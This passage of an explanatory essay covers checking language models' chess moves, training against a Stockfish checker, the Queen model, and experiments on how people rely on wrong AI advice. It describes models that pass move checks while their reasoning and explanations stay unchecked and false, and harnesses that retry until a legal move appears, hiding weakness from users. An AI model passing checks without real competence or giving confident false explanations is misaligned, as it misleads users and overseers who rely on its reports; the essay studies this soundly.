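If a rule comes up in a random game with probability $r$, the chance that $N$ independent games all miss it is

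$$(1-r)^N$$

With $r = 0.0253$ and $N = 40$, this chance is 36 percent. Getting it below 5 percent would take 117 games. In the experiment, 9 of 20 generated programs passed the check, and for all nine, the rule had decided none of the sampled games.

The nine programs then scored 34.5 percent against an opponent that searched with the complete rules, counting a draw as half a win. Two players with the complete rules scored 49.9 percent in the same setting. The generated programs may have had other faults, so Aguilar Martín repeated the test with a hand-written program that lacked only this rule. It scored 40.4 percent, and the complete version scored 49.5 percent, over 4,800 games in total.

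The missing rule determines who wins and has no effect on which moves are legal, so these programs gave bad advice while obeying every rule about movement. The same arithmetic also applies to a rare rule about legal moves. If a special kind of capture comes up in one random game in a thousand, there is a 99 percent chance that it won't come up in ten test games.

Aguilar Martín gave the language model 54 real situations in which the rule had decided the game, and it still didn't work out the rule. When the rule was in the instructions, the model coded it correctly at the first attempt. Better test games also help. In another invented game, a faulty program passed 8,156 checks drawn from 2,000 random games and then lost every match. Replacing one of those random games with one played by a competent program exposed the fault.

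### Training against a checker

The tools described so far leave the model unchanged, but a developer can also use a checker during training and reward the model for answers that pass. Liu and colleagues did something close to this with Qwen3-8B, one of the weakest models in their tests. They first trained it to imitate chess discussions, along with selected games from their own competition. They then had it choose moves and rewarded it based on Stockfish's evaluation of those moves.

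Without a legal-move list, the original model gave a legal move in 9.8 percent of the 1,000 test positions. Imitation raised this to 66.3 percent, and the reward then raised it to 87.6 percent. With the list, the share of the model's moves that were among the engine's top three rose from 13.4 to 40.2 percent over the whole of training, which put the small model level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the Stockfish reward depended on move quality as well as legality, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding legality alone.

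Training made the model much better but not reliable. In actual games without the list, 30.7 percent of its attempts were illegal. That rate is higher than the 12.4 percent failure rate on the test positions partly because it includes repeated failures on the same move. The model lost 9 of 16 games, all by forfeit, after an average of about six moves.

The trained model also did poorly at a more basic task, naming the piece on a given square and listing its legal moves. It named 79.0 percent of pieces correctly, but only about half of the moves it listed were legal. So it could usually find one legal move without knowing which moves were legal. This resembles the local heuristics that some researchers have found in networks trained on game records. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model still depends on memorised patterns.

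Rewarding a model for its final move also leaves its reasoning unchecked. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their training games may include bad reasoning that happened to end in a good move. Tang raises the same objection to another chess model, C1-4B, which was rewarded only for its moves, though its developers suggested that its written reasoning could help explain positions to people. Tang also cites an experiment in which models trained on incorrect or incoherent reasoning were at least as accurate as before, so accurate answers don't guarantee that the reasoning makes sense.

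### A language model with an engine's network attached

Checking a language model's moves can't give it chess knowledge it lacks. In October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton tried to supply that knowledge directly by connecting a small language model to the network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. In the combined model, called Queen, the engine's network processes the position, and extra layers pass its internal numbers to the language model as it writes.

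The researchers first trained the connection with questions that a program can answer, such as which pieces attack d5 after a certain move. They then had the model imitate explanations by GPT-5.6 Sol and improved it over seven rounds. In each round, the model analysed the positions its candidate moves led to, and another language model merged these analyses into an explanation of the original position. The researchers added the merged explanation to the training data only if Stockfish rated its main line higher than the old one.

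Queen reached a rating of 2697 on the chess site Lichess's scale, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 there. An early version of the model was rated 1782 with the engine's network and 514 without it, though 514 is a minimum value that the researchers also gave a model that lost all 32 of its games. In tactical puzzles, the early version's first move avoided a serious mistake 73.9 percent of the time with the network and 9.7 percent without it.

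Bhaskar and colleagues used Stockfish to check the line of moves that each explanation gave as best play, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was given Stockfish's analysis, to grade the prose. The table gives the share of lines without a serious mistake in 1,000 positions from human games, and the grade out of 5 for using chess concepts correctly.

| Model | Rating | Lines without a mistake | Grade for concepts |
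|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 2697 | 66.6% | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 63.0% | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 61.5% | 3.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 47.1% | 2.94 |

Queen is by far the strongest player in the table but has the lowest grade for its prose. In the grading instructions, a 3 means an explanation is generally right but makes serious false claims about patterns on the board, and a 2 means it consists mostly of such claims. No human graded the prose, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have favoured its own style, so the exact grades may be unreliable. But the researchers accept that false claims about the position are a weakness of their method. These claims can survive the merging step and pass into the next round of training, because Stockfish checks only the moves.

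In one published example, Queen recommends a sensible queen move in a quiet position but describes a black knight on f8 as "still on its starting square". Black's knights start on b8 and g8, so this one must have moved.

### What a user no longer sees

Tools that enforce the rules remove the mistakes a beginner could catch, but they leave many that a beginner would miss, such as legal but bad moves and false explanations.

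The results of Liu and colleagues on the 1,000 test positions show what this can conceal.

| Player | Legal, no list | Legal, with list | Among the top three moves, with list |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 99.6% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.5% | 100.0% | 32.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4% | 99.6% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 96.2% | 13.4% |
| Random legal moves | – | 100.0% | 14.8% |

With the list, Qwen3-8B almost always made a legal move, but its moves were no better than random ones. A chess coach built on this model would look competent to a beginner and could give a fluent reason for every move. Without the list, nine in ten of its answers would fail, and the beginner would stop using it within minutes.

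The legal rate without the list ranked the ten models that had no special chess training in almost the same order as the quality of their moves with the list. The legal rate with the list was a poor guide to quality, since o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same rate but o3 found a top-three move more than twice as often.

A harness could preserve this information by showing the user how many proposals it rejected before one passed, or by returning "no answer passed" instead of retrying until it gets a legal answer. This would help only with weak models. The sentence about the queen's knight on f8 came from a model that plays at about grandmaster level, so a count of its rejected moves would have given the reader no reason to doubt it.

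## Experiments on how far people rely on wrong advice

The false remark about the knight on f8 does no harm to a reader who notices it. Researchers measure how often people notice such errors by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they accept the wrong advice.

### Two rates

Suppose a programmer gets 100 suggestions from a model, 80 of them right and 20 wrong, and sorts them like this:

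| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 72 | 8 |
| Wrong advice | 12 | 8 |

The *overreliance* rate is the share of wrong advice that the programmer accepts, here 12 of 20, or 60 percent. The *underreliance* rate is the share of right advice that the programmer rejects, here 8 of 80, or 10 percent. Someone who accepts all advice has an overreliance rate of 100 percent and an underreliance rate of 0 percent, so the two rates need to be read together. A person who can tell right advice from wrong will accept a clearly larger share of the right advice. The programmer accepts 90 percent of the right advice and 60 percent of the wrong.

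The overreliance rate can exaggerate the influence of the advice, because the programmer might have written some of the 12 wrong suggestions anyway. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) therefore also uses two stricter measures, which cover only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. One is how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was right, and the other is how often they kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong.

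Both measures require people to answer once before they see the advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) gives another reason to collect this first answer. People who see the advice with the question have less incentive to think for themselves, which can make overreliance look higher than it normally is.

### Longer explanations, more confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answer was to be right. Participants saw the question and the model's answer with an explanation, but not the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

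In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right answer about 75 to 78 percent of the time. People who had read the standard explanations were more confident in the right answer 59 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. So the models had information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached the reader.

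Participants also overestimated how often the models answered the exam questions correctly. This is partly because the researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence. GPT-3.5 got 55 percent of them right and PaLM 2 got 50 percent, and someone used to asking easier questions had no reason to expect such low scores. The choice of questions doesn't so easily explain why participants were bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

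The researchers then varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure", as they should be. They were more confident when explanations were longer, although length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The figure for random pairs was 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with only a statement of confidence.

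Steyvers and colleagues also estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the ratings where the two agreed. People judged more accurately whether the model was right, but their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because most participants knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer when the model sounded unsure. They chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions.

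Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested what makes people accept an answer. Each of the 308 participants got eight hard questions, each with two possible answers and a response from a fictional model called Theta. The table gives the percentage who agreed with Theta.

| Theta's answer came with | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
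| Nothing else | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| An explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Links to sources | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Both | 79.9 | 76.9 |

The researchers deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot got right, so many participants would have chosen the wrong answer without any advice. This helps explain why people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones in the first two rows, and it makes the differences between rows more informative than the percentages themselves. Explanations increased agreement whether Theta was right or wrong, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

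Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Readers agreed with wrong answers 69.7 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 percent when it was consistent. Some evidently noticed the contradictions, but most still accepted the wrong answers.

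Numerical confidence can mislead people too. In an experiment in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26 percent of participants noticed that an AI was overstating its confidence. People using that AI misused its advice at a rate of 41 percent, compared with 28 percent for people whose AI stated its confidence accurately.

### Programmers judging code

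Programmers also overlook wrong advice, even though they have training in the subject and can often test what they are told. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Kou and colleagues, 2023) examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from the programming forum and found incorrect information in 52 percent of them. Participants in the paper's user study overlooked the misinformation 39 percent of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answers 35 percent of the time, partly because the answers were thorough and well written. The 52 percent figure is now only of historical interest, but the findings about readers depend less directly on which model wrote the answers.

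A newer experiment measures both kinds of mistake. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge whether assertions written by a model were correct for the short functions shown with them. An *assertion* is a line of code that stops the program if a stated condition is false.

Participants accepted 74 percent of the correct assertions, an underreliance rate of 26 percent, and 51 percent of the incorrect ones, which is the overreliance rate. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

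One of the functions returns the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it correctly returns [1]. The incorrect assertion compares this result with [1, 1], which keeps the duplicates, and so it fails. The mistake is easy to miss because the assertion includes sorting, membership in both lists and counting. In follow-up sessions, ten developers thought aloud while judging assertions, and they often checked the parts of an assertion one by one against the function's description. An assertion like this one can pass such a check.

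Explanations in ordinary language did not help the programmers overall. Poor explanations made them less accurate than good ones did, and more confident than they were with no explanation (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5).

Every incorrect assertion in the experiment fails on at least one valid input, so running it on well-chosen inputs would have exposed the mistake. The result therefore shows how unreliable it is to check code by reading it, but not how well programmers do when they test it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are older models, wrote the assertions, and newer models may make mistakes that are harder or easier to spot.

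### Chess players and students

No published experiment seems to have measured how often chess players accept wrong advice from a language model. The nearest evidence comes from human advisers, and it shows players rejecting correct advice. In *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap* (Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul, 2025), 102 tournament players in Lebanon chose one of four evaluations of who stood better in a position and by how much. They then saw an adviser's answers and could change their own. One adviser was an International Master who got 75 percent right, and the other was a casual player who got 15 percent right, worse than guessing.

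The master's answers raised the stronger half of the players from 41.2 to 50.8 percent correct and the weaker half from 32.9 to 42.5 percent. Both groups gained 9.6 percentage points, but Bouacida and colleagues calculate that the stronger half could have gained 22 and the weaker half 30 by following the advice whenever doing so was better on average. Even when players knew the advice came from the master, about half of those who disagreed with it kept their own answer. When they didn't know which adviser they had, they showed no sign of being able to tell good advice from bad.

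These chess players knew the field, had already committed to an answer, and saw the adviser's choice without an explanation. At least one of these conditions didn't hold for most participants in the chatbot experiments. Any of these differences could explain why the chess players relied too little on advice and the chatbot users too much. Expertise alone probably isn't the reason, since *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) reports that even beginners at the strategy game Diplomacy didn't follow an AI's advice blindly.

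Accurate advice can also make people perform worse afterwards. *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* (Poulidis, Ge and colleagues) describes an experiment with about 300 chess players, 36 of them with master titles. At critical moments in a game, a program either showed the best move or only warned the player that the moment was important. Players did better with either kind of help than with none. Being shown the move helped more at that moment, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over their later moves. The warning improved later moves as well, and gave expert players over 70 percent of the benefit of being shown the move.

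Narayanan, Panjwani, Sen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Human Performance With Value-aware Interventions* that the best move is best only if the right moves follow it, so a player who can't find those moves may do worse after good advice.

A trial in a Turkish high school found a similar harm in mathematics. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the researchers divided nearly 1,000 students into three groups for four 90-minute practice sessions in autumn 2023. One group had only textbooks and notes, one had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and one had a version with safeguards for learning. Bastani and colleagues, who published the trial in PNAS in 2025, report that once access ended, students who had used the ordinary chatbot got grades 17 percent lower than those who had never had one. The safeguards largely prevented this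 drop.

The chatbot made mistakes, but the lower grades don't show how many of those mistakes the students accepted. Copying correct solutions could also have lowered their grades, because a student who copies gets no practice. Overreliance rates don't measure this harm, because they cover only cases where the advice was wrong.

### How many people check

In most of these experiments, participants could do little more than read the advice and decide. Outside a laboratory, people can usually look things up, and some researchers have let participants do the same.

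Shaw and Nave let 359 people consult ChatGPT while they answered reasoning and knowledge questions. More than half did, according to AI Productivity's *UPenn Study*. Participants followed ChatGPT's advice 92.7 percent of the time when it was right and 79.8 percent of the time when it was wrong.

Capraro, Marcoccia and Quattrociocchi asked people about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and offered help from a model chosen because it usually got these questions wrong. Accuracy fell from 27 to 9 percent while confidence rose from 30 to 76 percent, according to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. The rise in confidence is more worrying than the fall in accuracy, which is unsurprising given the choice of model. Paying people for accuracy helped only a little, raising the share willing to admit they didn't know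 from 3 to 8 percent.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, give the best count of how many people check a chatbot's answers. They showed 199 people six hard factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the page, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants could click a button to search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Of the 199, 82 (41 percent) opened at least one ordinary web page for every question, 63 (32 percent) never opened one, and 54 opened one for only some of the questions.

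Participants' checking of answers elsewhere did not differ measurably between right and wrong answers. Their general trust in chatbots mattered much more, and those who trusted chatbots checked less. Participants were somewhat more likely to check when they thought a question was difficult for the chatbot, but this didn't help them identify which answers were wrong.

Consulting another AI predicted a right answer, but opening more web pages didn't, perhaps because Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which online sources conflict or only partly fit. For such questions, a web search is a much weaker check than a chess library is for a move. People agreed more with wrong answers from a version of the chatbot that used emojis and friendly phrases, but this effect only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

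In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where checking took a single click, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source and 45 opened one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got 37.0 percent of the questions right, compared with 24.2 percent for those who didn't. Since participants chose whether to click, some of that difference may come from other differences between the two groups.

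Programmers say they check more often, but not always thoroughly. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 developers who use AI. Of these, 73.3 percent said they run the code and look at the output, 26.7 percent said they use unit tests, and 25.0 percent said they read every line before running it. Nearly all (99.1 percent) had at some point accepted AI-written code that turned out to have a subtle bug. Most programmers could presumably say the same about code written by people, which makes the figure less alarming.

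Survey respondents who said they read carefully also reported fewer of these bugs. However, the answers are self-reported, and someone who wants to seem careful might give both. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) cites an analysis of recorded behaviour in which developers with AI assistance ran their code less often per hour.

The order in which people check an AI's work also matters. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites a study of 22 professional analysts who first looked at what the AI had done and did not ask whether the result made sense until something seemed off. They could therefore easily miss a wrong result that looked plausible.

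### When a check is worth its cost

Not checking is sometimes sensible. Let $p$ be the chance that the advice is wrong, $L$ the loss if a wrong answer slips through, and $c$ the cost of a check. Without a check, the expected loss is $pL$. A check that catches every error costs $c$ and removes this loss, so it pays when

$$pL > c$$

Many checks catch only some errors. If a check catches a share $d$ of them, the expected cost with the check is $c + (1-d)pL$. This is lower than $pL$ when

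$$d\,pL > c$$

The loss $L$ should include only what an early discovery saves, because a wrong answer has to be replaced whenever somebody finds it.

The pay in these experiments makes the participants who never checked the advice look less careless. Yazan and colleagues paid £12.50 an hour plus £0.10 for each right answer. At that rate, a check longer than about 29 seconds took time worth more than the bonus, even if the chatbot was certainly wrong and the check was certain to give the right answer. Kim and colleagues paid everyone the same $3.75, so right answers earned nothing extra. People may well check more when a mistake would harm them, so these experiments are a poor guide to how often people check advice about their money or their health.

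The rule may also explain why so many people in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues checked either everything or nothing. If someone can't tell which answers are doubtful, $p$ looks about the same for all of them, so the rule leads to the same decision each time.

An adviser that gives reliable warnings can save its users time. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong, each uncaught error wastes 20 minutes, and each check takes 3 minutes and always works. Checking nothing wastes 200 minutes, and checking everything takes 300. Now suppose the adviser marks 20 answers as doubtful, and 8 of the 10 errors are among them. Checking only those 20 takes 60 minutes, and the two remaining errors waste 40, for a total of 100 minutes. Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that a chess program that gives strong recommendations but can't identify when its analysis is unreliable may be less useful than one with well-calibrated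 confidence.

In Churilov's April 2026 test, about 4 percent of the software packages that models mentioned didn't exist. If nobody has registered the invented name, the install command fails and the programmer loses perhaps a minute. The expected loss is then about 2.4 seconds per package, which is less than it takes to look one up by hand.

Malware is much rarer but far more expensive. At least one of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked came to carry malware within about six months. Multiplying the two rates gives a chance of roughly 1 in 57,000 per recommended package. This is a crude estimate, because attackers would choose names that models repeat often. Suppose checking the package's age, author and history takes a minute, costs $1 of a programmer's time and would always expose the malware. The check is worthwhile if an infection would cost more than about $57,000. It could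 easily cost that much for a company that holds customers' data, but probably not for a student with nothing valuable on their laptop. Checking only that the package exists would not help, because the malicious package does exist and $d$ is therefore zero. If a program checks the package's history automatically, $c$ is close to zero and the check is worthwhile for almost everyone.

A teacher asks GPT-6 Astra to recommend a move in each of 20 chess positions for a printed worksheet for 30 pupils. The model's first attempts in full games were illegal 0.5 percent of the time. At that rate, the worksheet would contain 0.1 illegal moves on average. If each illegal move wastes five minutes for every pupil, or 150 minutes in all, the expected loss is 15 minutes. Entering the moves on an online board to check that they are legal takes about five minutes, so the check is worth doing.

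A single player who tries the same moves at home would discover an illegal one immediately and lose about a minute. The expected loss across all 20 moves is six seconds, so a separate legality check isn't worthwhile. Checking the quality of the moves with an engine may be worthwhile, because the loss could be much larger if the pupils learn bad moves and play them for years.

### Advice that nobody can check

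Some advice, such as whether to change careers or how to settle a quarrel with a friend, cannot be checked. People can only estimate how likely it is to be wrong, and they disagree about how much evidence from chess, mathematics and code can contribute to that estimate.

The main evidence that the weakness is general comes from Mancoridis and colleagues, who found that models often misused concepts from literature and psychology even after defining them correctly. Illegal chess moves may just be an easily counted version of the same problem. Nobody gave people the same tasks, but this evidence does come from fields without automatic checkers.

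People's expectations could make such a weakness more dangerous. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes work by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan on how people judge what a model can do. People generalise about a model as they would about a person, for instance by assuming that someone who is strict about grammar also writes good sentences. Someone who reads a model's good explanation of a chess opening will therefore tend to expect sound moves from it. An illegal move shows them that they expected too much, but someone who asks about a friendship may never find out whether the advice was sound.

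People usually reply that chess is an unfair sample, because developers put little effort into it and users mostly ask models for other things. Lawsen made a similar reply to the Tower of Hanoi experiment, arguing that a user would more sensibly ask for a program than for a list of thousands of moves.

There is good evidence that training effort matters. For example, a small model made far more legal moves after Liu and colleagues trained it on chess. The rate of illegal moves in chess is therefore a bad estimate of the error rate on common questions, such as those about cooking.

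But many questions that matter to people are also rare. Developers may have put even less effort into training a model to answer questions about an unusual lease clause than into training it to play chess. Such a question may be more like a board with randomly placed pieces than a familiar opening. Lack of training also explains only why a model makes mistakes, not why it sounds confident when it makes them.

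Fields where answers can be checked automatically may also make models look too good. Developers can automatically reward a model for a proof that Lean accepts or a program that passes its tests, but not for sound career advice. Tang has raised a narrower version of this objection about a chess model rewarded only for its moves. Queen, the model built by Bhaskar and colleagues, is a good example. Stockfish checked its moves during training, but nothing checked its explanations against the board, and the explanations are far worse than the moves.

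This doesn't prove that advice in unchecked fields is worse. Developers can also train models with people or other models as judges, and models have become much better at ordinary prose proofs, which no program can fully check. But the quality of such training depends on the judges. The experiments by Steyvers, Kim and Kaufman and their colleagues suggest that human judges may favour answers with long explanations, or with any explanation, even when the answers are wrong.

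These arguments don't settle whether the error rate for uncheckable advice is higher or lower than for advice that can be checked. The evidence about readers is easier to extend to uncheckable advice, because much of it comes from general-knowledge questions rather than from chess or code. Participants could not reliably recognise a wrong answer by reading it, and those who searched the web did not reliably find the right one. Even if models make fewer mistakes in advice about careers or friendships than in chess, people will probably miss a larger share of them.
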